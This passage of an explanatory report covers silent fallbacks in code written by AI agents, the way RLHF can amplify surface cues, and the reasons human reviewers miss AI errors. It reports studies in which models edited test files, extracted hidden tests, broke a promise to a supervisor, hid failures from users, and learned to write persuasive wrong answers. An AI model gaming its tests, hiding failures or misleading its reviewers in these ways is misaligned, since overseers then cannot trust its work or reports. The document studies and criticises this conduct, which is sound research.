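Returning 0 also causes trouble because 0 can be a real price. If the shop sends out free replacement cuffs, the checkout page receives 0 for both a free cuff and a failed query. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system for running agent-written code inside a larger program. Its function avoids this problem by returning a value that holds either the result or the error report, so the calling code can handle failures separately from results.

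### Three questions about a fallback

The checkout page in the rewritten code has a try block, and the harmful function has one too, so a reviewer can't judge error handling by whether a try block is there. She can ask three questions instead:

1. Is the failure expected?
2. Is the substitute value correct for the caller?
3. Does anyone learn that it happened?

An expected failure is one the programmer could have named in advance, such as a lost connection. A wrong table name is a mistake in the program, and a fallback should not hide it. The harmful price function catches both because line 5 isn't limited to particular exceptions. It also fails on the second question, since 0 is not the price of the monitor. It does slightly better on the third, but only if someone reads the log.

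A cached page is a harder case. Suppose the shop's instructions for fitting the cuff come from a separate server, and when that server is down, the shop shows a copy it saved an hour earlier. Servers sometimes go down, so the failure is expected. Instructions rarely change within an hour, so the copy is almost certainly what the customer needs. If the program also alerts the staff and shows on the page when the copy was saved, this fallback passes on all three questions and is better than an error page.

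Without the alert, the same code becomes harmful. The server could stay down for weeks while a customer with the wrong size of cuff kept reading instructions that the company had since corrected. A sensible programmer would also limit the copy's age.

Whether a substitute value is correct also depends on the caller. An hour-old copy of the price is fine for an advert that says "from about €49", but it might be wrong at checkout, because a sale could have ended since. The company could decide to honour the old price, but an agent shouldn't make that business decision inside a function that nobody reads closely.

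In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a real case in which a default seemed reasonable but went wrong. He was building an app for concert-goers with the help of AI agents, including Claude Code. The app was supposed to mark each show as live when it began, notify the fans and open a chat. On the day this feature launched, the server had no time-zone data, so the program could not work out when any show started. It skipped them all without logging an error.

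A later version skipped any show with missing details. Of 684 scheduled shows, 176 had no start time and 204 had no venue coordinates. The fix defaulted to a 7 PM start and New York time, and never skipped a show. The next evening, the database contained two entries for the same concert. The real one had the correct start time of 7:30, but the duplicate had none, so it went live first, at 7:00. Fans who had signed up for the real entry got no notification, and the chat opened on a page with no attendees.

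Missing start times were expected by then, and 7 PM is a fair guess for a concert. That guess would have been good enough for a listing marked "time to be confirmed", but not for code that sends notifications. The program also gave no indication that the time was a guess.

Meiklejohn had the agent log its mistakes, and 13 of the 64 incidents involved a hidden or swallowed failure. These are the agent's own reports from one person's app, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

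The third question needs care because a report of a failure can get lost. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working AI system whose audit counted only checks marked "fail". Checks that crashed were marked "error", so the audit left them out and printed "all invariants hold". In a related fault, 67 checks passed every time for months without running any code. This was discovered only when a deliberate sabotage, meant to prove that a new check worked, did not trigger the check.

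The caller is often another AI agent, which may not notice a failure either. In *SilentProbe* (2026), agents queried real online services that could return an empty result for a faulty request. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended this way, the agent falsely reported that there was nothing to find. Agents tried a different query in only 11 of these runs, and none of those attempts recovered the data.

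Attaching a warning to the bad value may not be enough. Agents tested in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) often mentioned the warning and became less confident, but they still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%. These results are a reason to be wary of line 6 in the price function, which records the failure while line 7 supplies a number to the rest of the program.

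### Accounts from people who use coding agents

The claim that agents write too many fallbacks comes mainly from programmers' own experience. Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, reports the problem in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. He wanted to group a wiki's pages by topic using the Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network of linked items. He writes that an agent given such a task will usually add a simpler method, such as alphabetical grouping, in case the Louvain method fails. The user may then not know which method produced the groups.

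He thinks this matters most for prototypes. A programmer who changes a real product can remove the fallbacks before submitting the code, but someone trying out an idea usually looks at the results and not at every line. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Louvain code scores 80 points where it runs but crashes on 60 of 100 test wikis, where the alphabetical fallback scores 50. The average is 62, so the programmer concludes that the method is mediocre and drops it, even though the method works well and the code has a bug.

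In January 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab published a list of nine failure patterns in AI coding agents. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit) and sorted hundreds of failures. One of their three main findings was that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors they should have reported to the user.

Two examples come from a journal app with a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. In one, the coding agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request failed and the app showed the user the fixed text "Today was a good day…". In the other, the code caught the error and wrote it to a developer log, while the user kept seeing "Generating…".

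The fixed text is more misleading than "Generating…" because a user who really did have a good day may think the summary works. Anyone who sees "Generating…" for five minutes knows that something is wrong.

Columbia DAPLab's list is good evidence that several tools produced such failures in late 2025. It doesn't include counts for each kind of failure or a comparison with human programmers building the same applications, so it can't show that agents produce these failures more often than people do. Newer agents may also behave differently.

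### The training explanation is a conjecture

Goedecke's "best guess" is that the habit comes from reinforcement learning, which for code often relies on automated tests instead of human ratings. He suggests that code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed, so models learn to include them. He also cites users of the code editor Cursor who blame reinforcement learning. He has no training data to support the idea and acknowledges that hidden instructions to the agents could be the cause instead.

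Suppose that during training the model writes the price function with the wrong table name. The lookup raises an exception, which stops the order and fails the test. If the function has a fallback that returns €0 instead, the order goes through and the test passes, so training rewards the fallback. But if the test also checks that the price is €49, both versions fail and the fallback isn't rewarded. The explanation therefore depends on how many training tests are this weak, which outsiders don't know.

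An experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the explanation more plausible. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automated grader that scores the model's code preferred a certain style, while users or other authorities preferred the opposite. The other set swapped these preferences. One of the three style choices was whether to catch exceptions with a fallback or fail at once.

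Later versions of the model followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones, on average across the three styles and 14 sets of tasks. This training run seems to have made the model more likely to write whatever it predicted would score well. The increase was smaller and less certain on a set of realistic agent tasks. The experiment doesn't show that real graders reward fallbacks, because the researchers made up the preferences.

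There is better evidence that code can pass tests and still be unacceptable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated test score, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted. Maintainers could cite poor code quality as a reason for rejecting a change, but the 24-point gap doesn't show how many of them objected to fallbacks.

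### Tests that never run the error handling

A reviewer may hope that passing tests make up for what she can't check herself. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of coding agents' code the tests run. They took merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) from five agents, ran each project's tests and recorded which of the added lines the tests executed. They could do this for 1,664 pull requests in Python and 213 in Java.

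| Kind of added line | Python lines | Missed by tests | Java lines | Missed by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try-catch | 1,356 | 81.0% | 43 | 86.0% |
| Raising an exception | 536 | 82.3% | 80 | 67.5% |
| Calling a function or method | 4,516 | 73.6% | 403 | 36.7% |
| Storing a value | 9,472 | 63.1% | 671 | 16.1% |

Dipongkor and colleagues call error handling the weakest spot in both languages, but in Python the contrast with other code is modest. Tests missed 81.0% of the try-catch lines, 73.6% of ordinary method calls, and 90.2% of "continue" statements, which skip to the next round of a loop. The bigger problem is that in about 65% of the Python pull requests, the project's existing tests didn't execute a single changed line.

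The contrast is much larger in Java, but it is based on only 43 try-catch lines, of which tests missed 37. The Java projects were also smaller than usual for the dataset.

The study's categories are a little unclear. The researchers say the try-catch figures cover lines inside try-catch blocks, but they labelled each line by the smallest piece of code that contains it, so "return 0" in the price function would probably count as a return statement rather than as try-catch code. The study has no figures for human-written pull requests, and it doesn't separate sound error handling from harmful fallbacks.

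The tests in these projects had usually not run the error-handling code, so a reviewer has good reason not to treat a passing test run as evidence about it. Even a line that a test does run can be wrong, as with the order that goes through at €0. Dipongkor and colleagues advise reviewers to look at the error-handling code first, which is sensible when time is short.

### Too much error handling or too little?

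CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, compared 320 pull requests that appeared to involve AI with 150 that appeared to be purely human. Accounts of the result conflict. According to Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a post sponsored by CodeRabbit, AI-generated pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors. But Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* says that gaps in error handling nearly doubled.

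CodeRabbit's own summary, *Our new report* (2025), says that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI pull requests, and that AI-generated code often leaves out checks for missing values and thorough exception logic. The sponsored post therefore has the finding backwards. It also lists the supposed extra checking among alarming issues, where it makes little sense. The post says CodeRabbit scanned 470 projects, but the summary says 470 pull requests.

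CodeRabbit profits if customers believe that AI code needs more review. It also inferred AI use from signs in the pull requests, and it admits that some of those it labeled human may have involved AI. The result is therefore only moderate evidence that AI code has more faults in its error handling, and it is not evidence that AI code contains more error handling.

*A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025), an independent paper, also found too few checks in cases where a model's code was less robust than the reference version. The code often lacked checks for missing values and for numbers outside the allowed range, and sometimes lacked a try-catch block that the program needed to stay stable.

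These findings are compatible with the complaints about fallbacks, because the same code can both lack a check and have a harmful fallback. The harmful price function never checks whether the product is in the table. If it isn't, line 4 fails and the fallback hides the failure. CodeRabbit could count the missing check, while Goedecke could complain about the fallback. Nobody seems to have counted how many harmful fallbacks agents write, or checked whether they write more of them than people do.

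### Do reviewers prefer code with fallbacks?

No known experiment shows that human reviewers rate code higher when it has more fallbacks. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers two versions of a program that differ only in whether they hide or report a failure, then asking how reliable each looks and what happens when the database is down.

Some researchers treat error handling itself as a sign of quality. *RobuNFR* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures the reliability of AI-written code by counting exception-handling statements per ten lines, and separately tests whether the code gives correct results. But the price function that gives monitors away scores higher on a count of try-except blocks than its replacement, which has none.

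The nearest experiment, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), used LLM judges. The researchers took correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems and changed them in ways that didn't affect how they worked. Adding the comment "correct code" made the judges more lenient. GPT-4o recognised 63.1% of the incorrect Python solutions without the comment and 51.0% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recognition of incorrect Java solutions fell from 84.8% to 65.5%.

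The experiment also tested adding functions that the program never used. These resemble needless fallbacks more than comments do, because they make the code look more elaborate. The effect differed between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, recognising 56.8% of incorrect Python solutions as incorrect instead of 63.5%, but GPT-4o became stricter, recognising 67.2% instead of 63.1%. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust a label in the code, but little reason to expect that extra code will make judges more lenient. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the added functions was a fallback.

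The weaknesses of LLM judges matter here because people often leave the review of agents' code to other agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI alone reviewed 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, and people alone reviewed 8.08%.

### What developers tell their agents

Some developers now instruct coding agents not to add needless fallbacks. A copy of the hidden instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code, published on a blog as *Claude Code System Prompt*, includes the line "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." The instructions also tell the model to check data only where it enters from outside, such as from users or other companies' services. Jamie (2026) quoted the same line in May.

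The line may no longer be in use. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* said the company had moved from giving Claude fixed rules to letting it use its own judgement.

The instruction covers only whether a failure is expected. A lost database connection can happen, so an agent could follow the rule and still return a price of 0. The guidelines in *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes another coding assistant, also call for finding the cause of a problem. They advise against catching an exception when the real fault is that the caller passed invalid data.

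Written instructions may not be enough to stop an agent from writing fallbacks. Goedecke has read that repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times works, but he says only that it "supposedly" does. Meiklejohn found that his agent could recite a rule and break it anyway, especially when he said something was urgent. He had more success with automatic checks that block changes, including one that rejects any version of the concert program that would again skip shows with missing details.

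CodeRabbit suggests asking the model for more safeguards where needed. This doesn't conflict with the advice above if the safeguard reports the failure, as the rewritten price function does when a product isn't in the table. But CodeRabbit's checklist for reviewers includes the question "Are error paths covered?", and a reviewer could truthfully answer yes for the original price function.

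## How training on human ratings produces the cues

Goedecke guessed that coding agents write fallbacks because training rewarded code that passed its tests. A similar explanation could cover long answers, headings and confident wording, with human ratings in place of tests:

1. Raters favour outputs that have certain surface cues, whatever the content.
2. A reward model fitted to their choices gives those cues a higher score.
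3. Training makes the language model more likely to produce whatever scores well.
4. The cues are easier to increase than quality, so they grow faster.

Earlier sections covered the evidence for the first step. For example, padding raised the ratings of peer reviews in Goldberg and colleagues' trial, and crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked fewer errors in assertive answers.

### From ratings to a score

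A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. Developers often fit it to pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena uses to score whole models.

The fitting procedure uses only the texts and the raters' choices, not the reasons for those choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that scored answers only on whether they had a list would fit these choices best by giving lists an extra 0.64 points, because in the Bradley-Terry formula a 0.64-point lead gives a 65.5% chance of being chosen. It would add the same 0.64 points even when a list made the answer worse.

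A reward model can also learn a cue that raters don't care about. Among pairs where only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have liked the jargon, or knowledgeable answers may just tend to contain technical terms. To separate these explanations, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature and change as little else as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models' scores conflicted with the human majority's choice more than half the time, mostly because the exaggerated version received a higher score.

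Across all five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. So people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions on average. They mostly liked lists, however, and the reward models' choices differed from the majority's on only about 15% of those pairs.

This partly conflicts with the first step of the argument, but the people in this experiment had about four minutes for each pair of answers and had to justify their choice. Raters who work faster may rely more on appearance. The result also shows that careful raters are not a complete safeguard. If jargon is more common in good answers in the training data, a reward model can score answers higher for it even though no rater did.

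### Why a cue can outgrow quality

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the score is an answer's quality plus a quarter of its length, both in comparable units. Quality counts four times as much as length, but training can only favour answers that the model writes. If its attempts at a hard question are about equally good but vary a lot in length, most of the differences in score come from length.

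If quality and length are unrelated among the attempts, and a small training step favours each attempt in proportion to its score, then

$$\frac{\text{increase in length}}{\text{increase in quality}} = \frac{w_L\, s_L^2}{w_Q\, s_Q^2}$$

Here $w_L$ and $w_Q$ are the weights of length and quality in the score, and $s_L$ and $s_Q$ are their standard deviations across the attempts. If length has a quarter of quality's weight but varies four times as much, it grows four times as fast (0.25 × 16). If the model can't answer the question, every attempt is equally bad, so $s_Q$ is zero and only length grows.

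These numbers are made up, but early experiments on RLHF found the same pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues found long answers overrepresented among the preferred answers in preference data, and that Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF dramatically amplified a slight skew of this kind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes another result from Singhal's group, which trained a model against a reward model based on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The model ended up writing long answers of lower quality.

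A model can also pick up an appealing style without RLHF. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models to imitate the answers of commercial chatbots. Raters liked the models' answers, but the models were no more accurate than before. Singhal and Gudibande both studied models that are now several generations old.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They distinguished three quantities. True correctness is whether an output is right, and human approval is whether an evaluator with limited time judges it right. Training reward is an automatic score that stands in for human approval, because having a person judge every output would cost too much.

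One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. An evaluator who could see the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, enough time to read about a fifth of the text. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

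The team hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged outputs for 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each one. No evaluator saw the same question twice.

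For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and one to people's judgements of arguments about such passages. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

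| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly improved. In the second setting, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

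Wen and colleagues calculated the rates of accepted errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on both sets of arguments, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

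Before training, the arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot because they contained contradictions or irrelevant evidence. After training, they consistently supported one side, their reasoning errors were subtler, and their evidence, sometimes invented or selectively quoted, seemed to fit. The programs written after training had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the tests in the dataset.

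Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and that reviewers accept 80% of the right ones, or 640 outputs. If they also accept 41.0% of the wrong ones, they accept 82 errors, and about 11% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If they accept 65.1% of the wrong ones, they accept 130 errors, and the share rises to about 17%. The total number of accepted outputs also rises, from 722 to 770, so a developer who tracked only approval would see an improvement of nearly five percentage points even though the model was no better.

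The result depends on the assumed rates. If half of all outputs are wrong, as roughly half were in the reading task, the share of errors among accepted outputs rises from 34% to 45%.

### Problems with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems in the reading task. During training, the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story.

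The language model could therefore do little more than guess, and the reward models could not distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. This is close to the case where $s_Q$ is zero. Training could make the arguments more persuasive but could hardly make the answers more accurate.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They had it reason step by step and gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

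They attribute the original failure in this setting entirely to the missing text, but the change of model or the step-by-step reasoning probably mattered too. In a follow-up test, they removed the text again and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not return.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that training software commonly cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long source.

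The second point has some merit, since the manager with ten minutes is such a person. But a rater's lack of time doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer questions about it. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. Their critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such answers. The reading results are better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, and the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is not a sensible estimate for a commercial chatbot.

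The programming result is stronger. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Even so, the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect, though they didn't rerun this experiment.

Both tasks used small models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. Wen and colleagues also note that they studied only two kinds of task, did not compare evaluators of different ability, and asked evaluators only to judge whether answers were right or wrong. Evaluators who give more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

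The critics agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They question how much it happens when developers train on ratings from paid annotators, which is the usual form of RLHF.

### Correcting the reward model

If a reward model scores answers higher for having a cue, developers can try to correct this before they use the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* started with pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. It added the feature to the answer that raters had rejected and trained the reward model to keep rejecting that answer. In the new examples, only the losing answer contains jargon, so jargon becomes a weaker predictor of the winner.

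After this training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The change in disagreement varied widely by feature. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had treated lists about as people did, so training them against lists moved them away from human judgement.

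A reward model's bias toward length is also hard to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues examined two corrections that weakened the link between reward and length. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

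*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias in a reward model can lead training to exploit others. Reward models rely on several correlated cues, each of which is somewhat informative about quality. If a developer stops rewarding length but still rewards confident wording, a model can raise its score by sounding more certain. Correcting one cue at a time may therefore change which cues make an answer misleading without making the answer less misleading.

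### Rewarding results instead of ratings

For some tasks, a computer can check the result by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or by running a program's tests. Developers can then use the check as the reward, so headings or a confident tone earn nothing if the answer is wrong.

Wen and colleagues found support for this approach in a version of their experiment that rewarded the model for choosing the right answer to a reading question, or for passing all of a program's tests. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure", because training had rewarded only the choice of answer, not the explanation. Such a model gives little help to a reviewer who can't check the answer, but it is also less likely to mislead her.

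But passing a test is also a proxy for being right. In the main programming experiment, the reward was an automatic check, yet training still produced programs that fooled more people because the check used only the two easiest tests.

Thorough tests won't help if the model can change them. Højmark and colleagues studied two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files.

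Højmark and colleagues then trained copies of these models on the same kind of invented documents they had used with o3. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. On short Python tasks, they measured how much more often a model used a certain way of building lists after learning that the grader favoured it than after learning the opposite. This difference averaged 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15.

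These models also wrote more defensive error handling when they believed that graders favoured it, and training that had taught them to cheat on tests strengthened the tendency. But in a longer task, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote try-except blocks, whatever the documents said about the grader.

The effect extends beyond coding style. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both versions came from a training run without safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently.

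Newer models also exploit tests. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

Most of what matters in the manager's market report has no automatic check. A program can confirm that the links open and the profit calculation adds up, but it can't easily detect whether the report left out the most important competitor. A developer who rewarded reports for working links would probably get more working links, whether or not the linked pages supported the sentences that cited them.

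## When careful review fails

Whatever a developer rewards in training, someone has to decide whether to accept the output. Some errors can't be found by reading the output, however long the reviewer spends on it, so the usual advice to read carefully is not enough.

### Reading, checking and redoing

A reviewer can read an output to see whether it makes sense, check it against an outside source or test, or redo the work independently and compare the results.

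Suppose the manager has a spreadsheet of last year's monitor sales.

| Quarter | Online | Pharmacies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 360 |
| 2 | 420 | 370 |
| 3 | 450 | 380 |
| 4 | 500 | 390 |
| Total | 1,770 | 1,110 |

The pharmacy total is wrong because its formula leaves out the fourth quarter. A second sheet lists returns, with 354 monitors from online customers and 30 from pharmacy customers. She asks an AI system which channel to expand and gets this summary:

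> Quarterly online sales fell by 25% over the year, from 400 monitors to 500. Quarterly pharmacy sales grew from 330 to 390. Customers bought 1,770 monitors online and 1,110 in pharmacies, so the company should expand online.

| Error | Reading | Checking each figure | Redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales "fell" from 400 to 500 | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| 330 instead of 360 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
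| Pharmacy total of 1,110 instead of 1,500 | Misses it | Misses it, because the spreadsheet has the same total | Catches it |
| No mention of returns | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if she opens the second sheet |

After returns, customers kept 1,470 monitors from pharmacies and 1,416 from the online shop, so the recommendation is probably wrong. She finds this out only if she catches both of the last two errors, since correcting either one alone leaves online sales ahead. The errors she could catch by reading or checking do not affect the decision.

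Redoing the work has limits too. If one pharmacy chain never reported its sales, a reviewer who repeated the analysis from the same spreadsheet would get the same wrong result. She would have to ask the chain for the missing figures. Redoing the work also takes the time that the AI system was supposed to save.

### Explanations or sources

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared people who could only read a model's explanation with people who could check sources. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

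The workers were in five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), including its verdict. The third saw the claims with ten Wikipedia passages, and the fourth saw the claims with both the explanation and the passages.

Across all the claims, people who read the explanations were right 74% of the time and took 1.0 minutes per claim, while people with the passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes. People with neither were right 59% of the time. The results were very different on the 22% of claims where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong.

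| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People shown a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Those shown only the passages did not, although their accuracy of 54% was still close to guessing. Adding the passages to the explanation brought no statistically reliable improvement over the explanation alone. The figures in the last column are imprecise because each person saw only about four claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

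Si and colleagues also looked at how people rejected wrong explanations. In the group that saw only explanations, the most common way (40.7%) was to notice that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. When people also had the passages, 63.5% of the correct rejections relied on the passages and only 15.9% on a contradiction.

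### Too little time

A reviewer who is short of time can still read the output, but she has to skip most of the checking. At 2.5 minutes per claim, the manager could check four claims in her ten minutes.

Si and colleagues found almost no relation between how long reviewers took and how accurate they were (a correlation of 0.10). In the group that saw only explanations, the correlation was −0.54, so people who took longer tended to do worse. The researchers describe the correlations within the groups as weak. A correlation of −0.54 is stronger than that suggests, though with 16 people in the group it could be partly chance. People may also have slowed down because they were struggling. But the extra time couldn't have helped much, because the study gave them nothing to look at except the explanation. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

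Time may still matter. Si and colleagues recorded how long people took but did not assign different time limits, and Wen and colleagues gave everyone on a task the same amount of time. An experiment on time pressure would have to give some reviewers three minutes and others thirty, with the same sources available to both.

### Too little expertise

An expert often has her own answer in mind when she reads someone else's, so she is partly redoing the work, but a novice has only the text to judge by.

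The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three experience levels gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and very experienced ones 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

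Training in the use of AI isn't a full substitute for such experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

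That difference is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the faulty advice may have been even larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

However, the other physicians received correct advice, and no group worked without AI. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

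Experts do reject some wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered on their own, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them, and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Committing to an answer first probably made this easier.

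### Evidence chosen by the system

An AI system chooses the sources it cites, so a reviewer who checks only those sources can miss errors that came from them. Suppose a report says that approval takes five months, citing an old page on the regulator's website, but the wait is now nine months. A manager who opens the page will see "five months" and conclude that the report is right.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, so the researchers could group those 48 cases by that judgment.

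| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These physicians considered whether the references supported each answer, not just how many there were, and their judgements were informative. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. Trusting supported answers was sensible overall, but it could mislead the physicians when a wrong answer seemed well supported. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so those 23 cases may have been harder.

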